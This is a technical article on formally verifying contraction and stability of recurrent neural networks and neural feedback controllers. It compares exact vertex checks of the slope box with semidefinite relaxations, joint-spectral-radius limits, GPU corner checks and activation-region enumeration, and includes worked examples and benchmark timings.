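# Soundness and navigability in verifiers for neural network dynamics: exact vertex checks against semidefinite relaxations

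## What a verifier for network dynamics decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically, rather than by testing, that a network has a stated property. This requires a formal definition of the property. Nobody can define formally which pictures show a dog, as Bollig notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), but one can define what it means for a classifier to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly. Much of the field deals with networks that turn an input into an output once. The networks here run over time, with each state feeding into the next, and the question is whether their trajectories settle or can oscillate or grow without limit.

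A verifier takes such a system and a safety property and either accepts the system or does not. It can accept a system that lacks the property, which is dangerous. It can also fail to accept a system that has the property, which is merely wasteful but makes the verifier unusable if it happens too often.

### The system and the properties

A simple system that already shows the difficulty is the firing-rate network, a recurrent network in continuous time:

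dx/dt = −x + φ(Wx + b)

The state x is a list of n numbers, one per unit. W is the n×n matrix of connection weights, b is a constant input, and φ is an activation function that acts on each component separately. The term −x pulls every unit back towards zero. The slope of φ between any two points lies between 0 and 1, as it does for the common choices of tanh, the sigmoid and the ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero).

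The slope bound makes the system tractable. Take two trajectories x and y of the same network and let e = x − y. Each component of φ(Wx + b) − φ(Wy + b) equals the matching component of We times some number between 0 and 1. Collect these numbers in a diagonal matrix D, and the difference obeys

de/dt = (−I + DW)e

where I is the identity matrix and D changes as the trajectories move. The set of all such D is the slope box. A proof that covers every D in the box covers every activation function of this kind, and it needs no knowledge of which slopes occur when.

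A neural controller in a feedback loop is a similar system. The network ψ takes the state of a machine or process and returns a control input, so the state evolves in discrete time as x(k+1) = f(x(k), ψ(x(k))). Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, studies this loop for polynomial f. When f is linear, the loop again consists of linear maps and activations with bounded slopes, but with more layers between one state and the next.

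Several properties could count as "safe". An equilibrium x* is globally asymptotically stable if x(t) → x* from every starting point and trajectories stay as close to x* as one likes when they start close enough to it. A weaker property is invariance, which holds for a set K if every trajectory that starts in K stays in K. With the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, the cube of states with all components in [0, 1] is invariant, because on the face x_i = 1 the derivative of x_i is −1 plus a number less than 1, so the state moves inwards. Invariance of the cube keeps the state bounded but doesn't guarantee that it settles.

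The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is smallest at x* and falls along every trajectory. *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) relies on a standard version of Lyapunov's theorem, under which every trajectory approaches x* exponentially fast if V lies between two positive multiples of ‖x − x*‖^α and dV/dt ≤ −k‖x − x*‖^α for some k > 0.

Contraction compares trajectories with each other and not with a known equilibrium. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, use the form

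‖x(t) − y(t)‖_P ≤ e^(−ct) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖_P, with c > 0

for any two trajectories x and y. The metric P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, and it defines the squared length ‖e‖²_P = e'Pe (the prime marks a transpose). A contracting network with constant input has exactly one equilibrium and forgets where it started. The choice of P matters, since a distance can grow for a while in the ordinary sense and still shrink steadily in a suitably stretched one.

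To see what a verifier must check, differentiate e'Pe along de/dt = (−I + DW)e. The result is −e'M(D)e, where

M(D) = 2P − PDW − W'DP

The network therefore contracts in the metric P if M(D) is positive definite for every D in the slope box. For a fixed D, this condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), meaning that a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknown P must be positive definite. A semidefinite program (SDP) optimises a linear function subject to such inequalities. For a finite list of slope matrices D_k that includes D = 0, one can maximise t subject to M(D_k) ⪰ tI and 0 ⪯ P ⪯ I, where X ⪰ Y, also written Y ⪯ X, means that X − Y has no negative eigenvalue. If the maximum t is positive, the resulting P makes M(D_k) positive definite for every D_k in the list. Solvers handle SDPs of moderate size in polynomial time, but the box contains infinitely many D, and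 even its corners number 2^n.

### Safe systems and accepted systems

For a given property, let S be the set of systems that have it and A the set that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if A is a subset of S, and complete if S is a subset of A.

A network with a single unit illustrates both sets. Its weight w is one number, the slope d is a number between 0 and 1, and the difference e between two trajectories obeys de/dt = (−1 + dw)e. The difference shrinks at every allowed slope exactly when w < 1, so S is the set of all w below 1. (At w = 2 and b = 1, a ReLU unit that starts at zero obeys dx/dt = x + 1 and grows forever.) A verifier that uses only the fact that φ never stretches distances, and not the fact that φ never decreases, has to allow for slopes down to −1, so it accepts only −1 < w < 1. That verifier is sound, but it rejects w = −2, a unit that inhibits itself and settles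 faster as a result. Gokhale and colleagues prove the same inclusion for networks of any size. Their conditions that use monotonicity accept every weight matrix that the conditions without it accept, and some others.

The acceptance rate measures the loss. It is the share of S that lies in A, under a stated distribution of systems and a stated time limit, and it means very little without that distribution. If w is uniform on [−3, 3], the safe part has length 4, the accepted part has length 2, and the rate is one half. With the same verifier, the rate drops to one fifth on [−9, 9], while on [−1, 1] every system is accepted.

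What belongs to S also depends on what we assume about φ. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a sigmoid unit with w = 3 contracts, although a ReLU unit with the same weight may not. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) gives an LMI that is necessary and sufficient for contraction across a class of nonlinearities. Such a test can be exact for the class and still reject weights that are safe with a particular nonlinearity in it.

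A verifier can be sound simply by rejecting everything, because A is then empty and the empty set lies inside any S. Such a verifier never makes a dangerous mistake, but its acceptance rate is zero. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, addresses this case in defining a safety gate for systems that change their own parameters. The gate must keep the total risk of false acceptances finite, and a gate that rejects everything does this with zero risk. Scrivens therefore adds a second condition, that the gate's true positive rate, which is the same as the acceptance rate, must have an infinite sum over all steps.

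Completeness alone is just as easy to achieve. A procedure that searches for a counterexample and accepts when it finds none will accept every safe system, because a safe system has no counterexamples. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make this observation about heuristic searches for inputs that fool a classifier. For a dynamical system, the equivalent is to simulate a few thousand trajectories and accept if none diverges.

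### Navigability

Someone who trains or repairs a network changes its weights in small steps, and the verifier has to accept the network after each step. Navigability therefore includes both the acceptance rate and the connectedness of A. A is connected if any two accepted systems can be joined by a chain of accepted matrices W₀, W₁, …, W_k, each within a small distance of the one before.

In verification, "navigability" is a label for the pair, not an established term. Evolutionary biologists used the word first. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* (2018) dates the idea to soon after Kimura's work on neutral mutations, when navigability appeared as a condition for molecular populations to evolve at all. Manrubia and Cuesta defined it in 2017 as "the ease with which alternative phenotypes are reached", as quoted in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*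 (2026). *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (2026) measures it as the probability that a low-fitness genotype reaches a high-fitness target region through single mutations that each raise fitness, averaged over 100 pairs of start and target. For a verifier, weight matrices correspond to genotypes and acceptance corresponds to rising fitness, although an accepted step need not improve anything.

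A verifier can satisfy either part without the other. In the one-unit example, A is the interval from −1 to 1, which is connected, but no chain of accepted steps leads from w = 0 to the safe value w = −2. A verifier with a time limit can show the opposite pattern if it finishes on most safe systems but runs out of time on a band of hard ones that separates two easy regions.

For contraction over the slope box, the safe set itself is connected, and the reason is short. Suppose P works for W, and multiply W by a number t between 0 and 1. Then D(tW) = (tD)W, and tD is again in the slope box, so P works for tW too. Every safe W can shrink to zero through safe matrices, and from zero one can grow any other safe W. This is less useful than it sounds: a route through W = 0 erases whatever the network had learned, so in practice the length of the detour matters as much as its existence. Gokhale and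 colleagues offer something better for the set that their own LMI accepts. They write each W in it as

W = 2√(1−c) Q^(−1/2) S₀ P^(1/2) − Q^(−1)P

where P is any positive definite matrix, Q any positive diagonal matrix, and S₀ any matrix that stretches no vector. Each of these three may vary over a convex set, so one can slide from one accepted W to another by moving the ingredients in straight lines, without passing through zero unless the ingredients happen to lead there.

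Engineers call a sound verifier conservative when it rejects much that is safe. Such a verifier has a low acceptance rate, though people who use the term usually don't give the rate. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) uses the word this way for verifiers that replace a network's exact computation with an approximation. At the other extreme, a complete verifier has an acceptance rate of 1 under every distribution, so A is at least as large as S.

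"Complete" has more than one meaning. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, require a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network. A procedure that tries ever more complicated proofs, eventually finding one for each safe system but running forever on the unsafe ones, is complete under the first definition but not the second. The set definition of completeness, S inside A, matches the first.

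### Where the conflict comes from

Under these definitions, a verifier can be both sound and navigable. If A equals S, the verifier is sound and complete because it accepts every safe system and no unsafe ones. Any path of small steps through safe systems is then also a path through accepted ones.

Such a verifier exists as an algorithm for some properties, but not for global asymptotic stability in discrete time if it must answer in finite time. Korda proves this for linear systems under a ReLU controller. The proof uses an older theorem by Blondel and colleagues that no algorithm decides stability for all systems x(k+1) = sat(Fx(k)), where sat clips every component to the range from −1 to 1. Since sat(s) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s − 1) − 1, a small ReLU network can reproduce any such system, so an algorithm that decided stability for ReLU controllers would also decide it for these systems.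 *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) extends the result to model predictive control, where the controller solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The problem remains undecidable even when the states are restricted to a bounded invariant box.

Contraction over the slope box is easier to decide. It reduces to finitely many matrix inequalities in one unknown P, so a sound and complete procedure exists, but it is slow. The conflict therefore begins when computing time is limited. Suppose every verifier gets the same amount of time, and let A be the set of systems a verifier accepts within it. The exact verifier may leave most large systems undecided. The faster verifiers stay sound by proving a stronger condition than necessary, so they fail to accept safe systems that don't meet that condition.

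The same contrast holds for feedforward ReLU networks. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a relaxation-based verifier needs a fixed number of passes over the weights, while a complete verifier's worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units whose on-or-off state is still undetermined. Brown and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to the problem's NP-completeness, so it depends on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. Particular families of networks may be much easier to verify than the worst case.

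### What a rejection means

A sound verifier may fail to accept a safe system, so a system it does not accept may be safe or unsafe. Szász and colleagues let a verifier return true, false or unknown, but "unknown" still covers two situations that need different remedies.

The system may be unsafe. A good verifier then returns evidence, such as a diverging trajectory, and the remedy is to change the network.

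A system can also be safe when no proof of the permitted kind exists. Gokhale and colleagues give a two-unit example where W has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). The corner of the slope box with slopes (1, 0) requires p₂₂ > 4p₁₁, where p₁₁ and p₂₂ are the diagonal entries of the metric P. The corner (0, 1) requires p₁₁ > 4p₂₂. No metric satisfies both, so a verifier that looks for a single P must reject the network.

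Its trajectories converge all the same. Measure z = Wx + b from its value at equilibrium, and let g₁ and g₂ be the activations shifted so that both vanish there. Then

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + 4g₂(z₂) and dz₂/dt = −z₂ − 4g₁(z₁)

Let V be the integral of g₁ from 0 to z₁, plus the integral of g₂ from 0 to z₂, plus (z₁² + z₂²)/16. In the time derivative of the two integrals, the cross terms 4g₁g₂ and −4g₁g₂ cancel. Applying the slope bound to the remaining terms of dV/dt gives dV/dt ≤ −(z₁² + z₂²)/16. A Lyapunov function with integral terms therefore proves that this network is globally stable for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1.

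The rejection is therefore a false alarm if the property is convergence, but correct if the property is contraction in a fixed metric P. More computing time doesn't change the result in either case. A larger family of certificates (the objects that count as proof) helps, such as one with other Lyapunov functions or other ways to measure distance, like the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021). Korda's method uses an SDP to search for polynomial Lyapunov functions, and Korda states that an infeasible program permits no conclusion about stability. The user can raise the degree of the polynomials and try again, but has no computable bound for deciding when to stop.

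Finally, the verifier may have run out of time. As Boetius and colleagues describe it, a branch-and-bound verifier takes a piece of the input space and computes a lower and an upper bound on a safety score that must not be negative. A lower bound of at least zero proves safety for that piece, and an upper bound below zero refutes it. If zero falls between the two, the verifier splits the piece and repeats. If time runs out with some pieces still undecided, a proof may have needed only one more split or a great many. In this case, more time or a faster machine can solve the problem.

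A user can sometimes tell the last two situations apart by running the verifier for longer. With a fixed family of certificates, the acceptance rate rises and then levels off below 1. An exact method's acceptance rate keeps rising, though on a large network it may rise too slowly to notice.

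## Checking every vertex of the slope box

A verifier only needs to check the contraction condition at the 2^n vertices of the slope box, where every slope is 0 or 1. For a given metric P this check is exact, but it scales poorly because the number of vertices doubles with each additional slope.

### Why the vertices are enough

The condition to check is that M(D) = 2P − PDW − W'DP is positive definite for every D in the box. It comes from the network's Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of dx/dt with respect to the state), which is −I + DW when D contains the slopes at Wx + b. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, but this is not a problem because *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* proves that it is enough for a contraction condition to hold at almost every state.

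Take any fixed vector e and write the condition out:

e'M(D)e = 2e'Pe − 2 Σ d_i (Pe)_i (We)_i

Each slope d_i appears only to the first power, with a coefficient that doesn't depend on the other slopes. For any e, the expression is therefore smallest at a vertex of the box, where d_i = 1 if (Pe)_i(We)_i is positive and d_i = 0 otherwise. So if M(D) is positive definite at all 2^n vertices, it is positive definite on the whole box. The converse holds because the vertices belong to the box.

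Contraction at rate c in the metric P requires M(D) ⪰ 2cP. This condition is also affine in D, so the largest c that satisfies it at every vertex is the best rate that holds over the whole box in that metric.

*Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis* states the more general argument that a convex function on a polytope takes its maximum at a vertex. It then shows that two vertices can be enough if the distance between two states is instead measured as the largest absolute value among the components of e. Row i of −I + DW then contributes −1 + d_i(w_ii + Σ|w_ij|), where the sum is over all j other than i. This expression depends on only one slope, d_i, so the all-off and all-on vertices cover the box for any number of units.

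The absolute values make an inhibitory connection count as much as an excitatory one of the same strength, even where inhibition keeps the network stable. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the true growth rate is 1, but the best bound from this kind of distance is 2, even after rescaling the components. Quadratic metrics give the correct value here, which is a reason to use them even though they require checking 2^n vertices.

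### Two units and four vertices

With P = I (ordinary distance), M(D) is positive definite exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DW, (DW + W'D)/2, is below 1. Let W_a have rows (−1, 2.8) and (1.15, −1), so that both units inhibit themselves and excite each other. At the vertex with slopes (1, 0), the symmetric part has rows (−1, 1.4) and (1.4, 0), and its largest eigenvalue is −0.5 + √(0.25 + 1.96), or about 0.987. The table gives this eigenvalue at all four vertices for W_a and for another matrix, W_b, with rows (−1, 2.9) and (1, −1).

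| Slopes of units 1 and 2 | W_a | W_b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.987 | 1.034 |
| (0, 1) | 0.262 | 0.207 |
| (1, 1) | 0.975 | 0.950 |

W_a passes, with a guaranteed rate of 1 − 0.987, or about 0.013, although the LMI of Gokhale and colleagues, restricted to the same P = I, rejects it. W_b fails at only one vertex, and with both units active it looks slightly safer than W_a.

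The failure at (1, 0) reflects real behaviour, because a ReLU network with these weights has neighbouring trajectories that move apart for a while in Euclidean distance. When unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, a difference e = (0.713, 1) between two trajectories initially lengthens by about 3.4% per unit of time. Its second component shrinks at rate 1 but also feeds into the first with weight 2.9, and the first grows fast enough to outweigh the shrinkage. Because W_b is invertible, every on-off pattern of Wx + b occurs at some state x, including this one.

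A verifier that skipped the mixed vertices would have accepted W_b. The trajectories in that example come together again later, but such a verifier can also accept a network whose trajectories never do. Let W have rows (2, −3) and (3, −3), and let P have rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). M(D) equals 2I at the all-on vertex and 2P at the all-off vertex, so both pass comfortably. But with ReLU activations and b = (−1, −10), both (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equilibria. Two trajectories that start at these points stay one unit apart forever, so the network can't contract in any metric. The check fails at the vertex (1, 0), where unit 1 excites itself with weight 2 and unit 2 is off, so it can't inhibit unit 1.

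Randomly sampling vertices doesn't help much either. In a network of 50 units where every weight is 1/50, only the all-on vertex fails with P = I, because a difference with equal components doesn't shrink there. A million random vertices have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including that vertex. Checking the all-on vertex first would catch this failure, but when W has mixed signs, the only failing vertex can be any vertex except the all-off one.

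A more directed search uses the formula for e'M(D)e. It starts from some D, finds the vector e that is worst for that D, uses the signs of (Pe)_i(We)_i to find the D that is worst for that e, and repeats. Each round takes little compute and never lowers the value, so this is a good way to look for a failure, but it can't prove that there is none. For W_a, the search from the all-on vertex starts with e = (1, 1). Then We = (1.8, 0.15), both signs are positive, and the search stops at the all-on vertex with 0.975, missing the 0.987 at (1, 0). If we multiply W_a by 1.02, the value at (1, 0) rises to 1.006 and the matrix fails, but the search still stops at the all-on vertex, now at 0.9945.

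### The cost of 2^n vertices

If checking one vertex takes a millisecond, which is ample time for a small eigenvalue problem, checking them all takes about 17 minutes for 20 units, 12 days for 30, and 36,000 years for 50. A machine a thousand times faster could handle ten more units in the same time.

This estimate assumes that P is already known. Usually it isn't, and the verifier has to solve all 2^n LMIs together, because one P must satisfy every one of them. When n = 20, P has only 210 free entries, but the program has over a million matrix inequalities. *Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares* (Parrilo and Jadbabaie, 2007) gives 10 to 40 as the usual number of iterations for an interior-point solver. Each iteration has to process every inequality. Even if an inequality still took only a millisecond, 30 iterations at n = 20 would take almost nine hours, and the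 solver would also need memory for the whole program.

One can avoid much of this by starting with a few vertices, solving for P, looking for a vertex where that P fails, adding it to the list and solving again. If no P satisfies the short list, none satisfies the full one, so a rejection may come early. Acceptance takes more computation because the last P has to pass at every vertex, including those never added to the list, and without some further argument that means 2^n checks.

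### What the check is exact about

The check decides exactly whether M(D) is positive definite over the slope box for the chosen P. A network can fail the check and still be safe, for two reasons.

The box may contain slopes that never occur in the network. Suppose two ReLU units have the same bias and the same incoming weights, so that both rows of W are (2, −3). They receive the same total input and switch on and off together, so the vertex (1, 0) never occurs. The check still includes that vertex, where the Jacobian has the eigenvalue +1, so the network fails the check for every P. But if P has rows (11, −7) and (−7, 6), M(D) equals 6I when both units are on and 2P when both are off. Both of these pass, as does everything between them, so the network contracts.

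This can't happen when W is invertible and the state may lie anywhere, because Wx + b then takes every value and each vertex is reached at some state of a ReLU network. It happens easily when W has low rank, or when the trajectories stay in a small region where some units never switch. A verifier can instead enumerate the activation regions that exist, which are the sets of states within which no unit switches on or off, but there may be very many of these too.

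The other reason is the metric. W_b fails with P = I but passes at all four vertices with P = diag(1, 2.9), which stretches the second coordinate. In this metric the guaranteed rate is about 0.297. No metric can give a higher rate, because the slowest direction decays at 2 − √2.9 ≈ 0.297 when both units are on. For W_a the same calculation gives at most 2 − √3.22 ≈ 0.206. So the check with P = I rejected W_b even though it decays faster than W_a, which passed.

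Solving for P removes this error when a suitable P exists. There may be none even when every trajectory converges, as with the network with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). For networks in discrete time, the theory of the joint spectral radius gives a partial answer to how much a verifier can lose by using only one quadratic metric.

### Joint spectral radius

Let the network be x(k+1) = φ(Wx(k) + b). The difference between two trajectories obeys e(k+1) = D(k)We(k), where D(k) may be a different member of the slope box at each step. At a vertex, DW is W with some rows set to zero. The question is whether long products of these matrices shrink, whatever the order of the factors.

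Blondel and Nesterov (2008), in *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius*, define this quantity for a finite set of matrices A_1, …, A_m as

ρ = limsup (max ‖A_σk ⋯ A_σ2 A_σ1‖)^(1/k) as k → ∞

where the maximum runs over all sequences of k matrices from the set. It is the largest long-run growth factor per step, and every sequence of products sends every starting vector to zero exactly when ρ < 1. For the slope box it is again enough to use the vertices. A product of matrices from the box is a weighted average of products of vertex matrices, so its norm can't exceed the largest of theirs.

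The condition ρ < 1 is equivalent to the existence of some norm in which every matrix of the set shrinks every vector, as Parrilo and Jadbabaie recall. The unit ball of that norm can have almost any convex shape that is symmetric about the origin. A metric P only allows ellipsoids. Let ρ̂ be the best factor that ellipsoids can prove, meaning the smallest number such that, in some metric P, no matrix of the set multiplies a length by more than ρ̂ (or by more than a factor as close to ρ̂ as one likes). For n×n matrices,

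ρ̂/√n ≤ ρ ≤ ρ̂

The √n comes from John's theorem, by which an ellipsoid can approximate any symmetric convex body in n dimensions up to that factor. If ρ < 1/√n, a common metric P must exist. With n = 100, this covers only systems whose differences shrink more than tenfold per step in the long run. Above that threshold, a common P may or may not exist. Ando and Shih (1998) showed that the threshold cannot be raised for arbitrary sets of matrices, so a sharper proof would not remove the conflict.

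Blondel and Nesterov add that the accuracy is also at least 1/√m for a set of m matrices. For two matrices, this guarantees about 70% in any dimension, which is a great improvement when the matrices are large. It doesn't improve the guarantee for the slope box, where m = 2^n is always larger than n.

A verifier could in principle bound ρ directly, without using a metric. For any length k, the largest norm among all products of k matrices, raised to the power 1/k, is at least ρ, and the same expression with spectral radii (largest absolute eigenvalues) in place of norms is at most ρ. The system is stable if the upper bound drops below 1 and not stable if the lower bound rises above 1. One of these eventually happens as k grows unless ρ is exactly 1, so the procedure accepts every system with ρ < 1 after finitely many steps. But a network with n units has 2^(nk) products of length k, which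 is already more than a billion for ten units and length three.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, prove that no algorithm can decide exactly whether ρ ≤ 1, even for two matrices with rational entries. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that move at random among finitely many states with probabilities that depend on the letter read. No algorithm can decide whether some word brings such a machine into an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold λ. Blondel and Tsitsiklis take the machine's transition matrices and add one matrix that restarts it from the accepting states and multiplies everything by 1/λ. If a word has an acceptance probability above λ, repeating the word and the restart makes the products grow in every round. If no word does, all products stay bounded. An algorithm for deciding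 whether ρ ≤ 1 would therefore solve the automaton problem. A standard construction then combines the whole set into two larger matrices.

They report that the strict question, ρ < 1, is NP-hard, and they leave open whether any algorithm can decide it. Blondel and Nesterov still describe this as open. *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, by Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov, refuted the finiteness conjecture, which held that some finite product always attains the maximal growth rate and would have let the two bounds above settle every case. The paper proves that there are two 2×2 matrices for which every periodic product converges to zero while some non-periodic infinite product does not. A verifier therefore cannot prove stability by testing periodic patterns of slopes, however long.

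These results concern arbitrary matrices applied in any order. In a network, the matrices DW all come from one W by zeroing rows, and the state determines the slopes and therefore the order. The problem can be easier for a special family of matrices, but having the state determine the order doesn't make it decidable in general. Blondel and Tsitsiklis prove that no algorithm can decide whether all trajectories stay bounded in systems that apply one matrix when a linear function of the state is non-negative and another when it is negative. They add to the state two scalar variables whose signs can follow any sequence, so the state can produce the matrices in any order.

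### Corner checks on a graphics processor

Checking exponentially many vertices is practical if the exponent is small. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) checks 2^n corners in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), where n is the number of state variables of the controlled machine rather than the number of neurons. Its example is a quadrotor with ten states (three for position, three for velocity, the thrust, and three angles), which gives 1,024 corners. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and a slope box over those 64 neurons would have 2^64 vertices, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

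The method bounds a smaller matrix, whose size depends on the number of state variables rather than the number of neurons. The metric, written P above, is here a neural network that varies with the state x, M(x) = Θ(x)'Θ(x) + aI. From the metric, the closed-loop Jacobian and the desired rate c, Harapanahalli and colleagues form an n×n matrix G, whose symmetric part must have no positive eigenvalue anywhere in a region X of states. Bound propagation, which carries intervals or linear bounds through the computation step by step, then gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of G over X. These limits define a box of matrices that contains every value G takes in X.

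A box with n² independent entries has 2^(n²) corners, more than 10^30 for n = 10. A 1994 lemma by Rohn reduces the number to 2^n. For a fixed vector v, the worst value of entry (i, j) is its upper limit if v_i v_j is positive and its lower limit if v_i v_j is negative. The worst corner therefore depends only on the signs of the components of v, which have 2^n possible patterns. Opposite patterns give the same corner, so 512 checks are enough for ten states. The argument is the same as for the vertices of the slope box, with the signs of v replacing the signs of (Pe)_i(We)_i.

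G is deliberately not symmetric. The usual contraction condition uses the symmetric matrix S = G + G'. The two forms are equivalent at any single state, but their propagated bounds can differ because interval methods treat repeated occurrences of a variable as independent. In a one-dimensional example from Harapanahalli and colleagues, the bounds for S run from −5.75 to 1.5, which is inconclusive. The bounds for 2G, which equals S in one dimension, run from −5 to 0, so the condition holds.

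Training replaces the large SDP. The loss function includes the largest eigenvalue over all corners, so gradient descent adjusts the controller and the metric until the worst corner passes the check. A loss of zero is the certificate. The region covers positions within 10 units of the origin, velocities up to 5, and roll and pitch up to π/8, and it grows in a hundred stages during training. At each stage, the method cuts the region into 100 pieces along roll and pitch to keep the bounds tight. Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds, including 62 seconds of compilation, on an NVIDIA RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card.

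If every step evaluates all 100 pieces, each step checks about 100,000 corners of G in some 56 milliseconds, or roughly half a microsecond per corner. That is about two thousand times faster than the millisecond assumed above. Even if larger matrices took no longer to check than 10×10 ones, checking a slope box with 50 units at this speed would take nearly twenty years.

The corner check is exact for the box around G, but the box is larger than the set of values G takes, so the check may fail at a corner that no state produces. The guarantee is also local, covering two trajectories only while they and the shortest path between them in the learned metric stay inside X. The method doesn't prove that they do. In the simulations, some trajectories left X, and although the controller brought them back, the certificate doesn't cover the time they spent outside.

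## Activation regions and the hardness of exact answers

The vertex check covers every combination of slopes, including combinations that no state of the network produces. In a ReLU network, the combinations that occur correspond to the activation regions. A network with few inputs has far fewer regions than combinations, so a verifier that checks only the regions can sometimes give exact answers for networks with hundreds of units.

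### Counting the regions

Take one hidden layer of n ReLU units on d inputs. Unit i switches where w_i·x + b_i = 0, which is the equation of a hyperplane (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3). The regions are the pieces into which the n hyperplanes cut the input space. To count them, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier hyperplanes cut each new one into pieces, and every piece splits one existing region in two. The largest possible number of regions, R(n, d), therefore equals R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), which works out as

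R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n things. For 100 units this is 5,051 with two inputs and about 1.9 × 10^13 with ten, against 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, slope combinations.

The true number of regions is lower when hyperplanes are parallel or coincide. *HyParLyVe* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) uses Zaslavsky's theorem, which gives the exact number for any arrangement. Two parallel lines crossed by a third make six regions, one fewer than three lines in general position. A network of 20 units can compute |x₁| + … + |x₁₀| using two units for each coordinate, both of which switch on the same hyperplane. This network has 1,024 regions, while the formula above gives a maximum of 616,666.

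Recurrent networks don't benefit in general. Their n units receive n state variables as input, so the binomials from C(n, 0) to C(n, n) add up to 2^n, and all 2^n patterns occur when W is invertible and the state may lie anywhere. If W has rank r, however, the units' inputs vary in only r independent directions, and at most R(n, r) patterns occur, which is 20,876 for 50 units and rank 3. With a given metric P, a ReLU network contracts if M(D) is positive definite at the patterns that occur, because the slopes that govern the difference between two states are an average of the patterns along the line between them. At a millisecond per check, this takes 21 seconds, compared with 36,000 years for all 2^50 vertices.

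In a deeper network, the input to the second layer is an affine function of x within each region of the first layer, so the second layer's units cut that region with further hyperplanes. A network with L layers of n units therefore has at most R(n, d)^L regions.

### Hyperlyve

A Lyapunov function for a machine usually has few inputs, because its input is the machine's state. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) checks Lyapunov functions V that are ReLU networks, so the activation regions are those of V. The system dx/dt = f(x) is smooth and may contain a neural controller. The check does not replace f with a piecewise-linear approximation.

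The algorithm first lists the regions of V in a chosen domain. Each region is a polytope, whose flat sides are called facets. Starting from one region, the algorithm crosses each facet by flipping the unit that switches there, or all such units if several share the hyperplane. A small linear program then finds the largest ball that fits inside the new polytope. If the radius is practically zero, there is no region on the other side. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new region to the queue unless its pattern is already on the list. Because the regions tile the domain, this search reaches all of them. For deeper layers, the same search runs separately inside each region of the previous layer, so many processor cores can work at once without sharing a list.

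Flipping several units together matters because V must be zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. An affine function can't have an isolated minimum inside a region, so the origin must be a corner where several hyperplanes meet. Yarbrough and colleagues set all first-layer biases to zero so that the layer's hyperplanes all pass through the origin. RPM, an older enumeration tool, returns wrong results for networks with such corners.

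The next step is to test positivity. V is affine on each region, so its minimum there is at a vertex, and evaluating V at the vertices is enough.

The test for decrease is harder. The gradient g of V is constant inside a region, so only f varies in dV/dt = g·f(x). A local optimiser searches for a point where dV/dt is not negative. If it finds none, bound propagation gives an affine upper bound on g·f(x) over a box around the region. The box may be much larger than the region, so a linear program tightens the bound using the region's inequalities. If the result is inconclusive, the algorithm splits the box in half and repeats. The algorithm adds any counterexamples to the training data for V, and the cycle continues until none remain.

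Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if it can split boxes without limit. Their definition allows dV/dt to be zero away from the origin, but the test rejects such a V, so completeness holds only for functions that strictly decrease. The implementation also leaves out a cube around the origin that extends 10^−6 in each direction, because f(x) approaches zero there and numerical bounds can't show that dV/dt is negative.

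One test system, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, is globally stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. Yarbrough and colleagues certify it on the square where both coordinates lie between −10 and 10, and they describe the result as stability throughout the domain. But at (10, 10), dx₁/dt is 90, so the trajectory leaves the square at once. The certificate guarantees convergence to the small cube only from states in a set V ≤ c that fits inside the square.

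### Sizes, times and failures

The experiments ran on a 64-core processor with a one-hour limit. The first time in the table covers training and checking together, averaged over the successful runs. For one valid V, the last two columns compare the check against α,β-CROWN, a general branch-and-bound verifier that could use a graphics processor.

| System | State variables | Units in V | Regions | Training and checking (s) | Checking alone (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) |
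| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polynomial system above | 2 | 16 | 73 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 10,868 | 43 | 11.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | 42 | 3,010 | 3,194 | 143.2 | over 3,600 |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | 24 | 107 | 77 | about 3 | over 3,600 |

The robot arm has fewer regions than the Lorenz system, but its check takes twelve times as long. Most of the computation goes into bounding the dynamics, which include a tanh controller with four layers of 64 units. Training and checking together came within seven minutes of the time limit.

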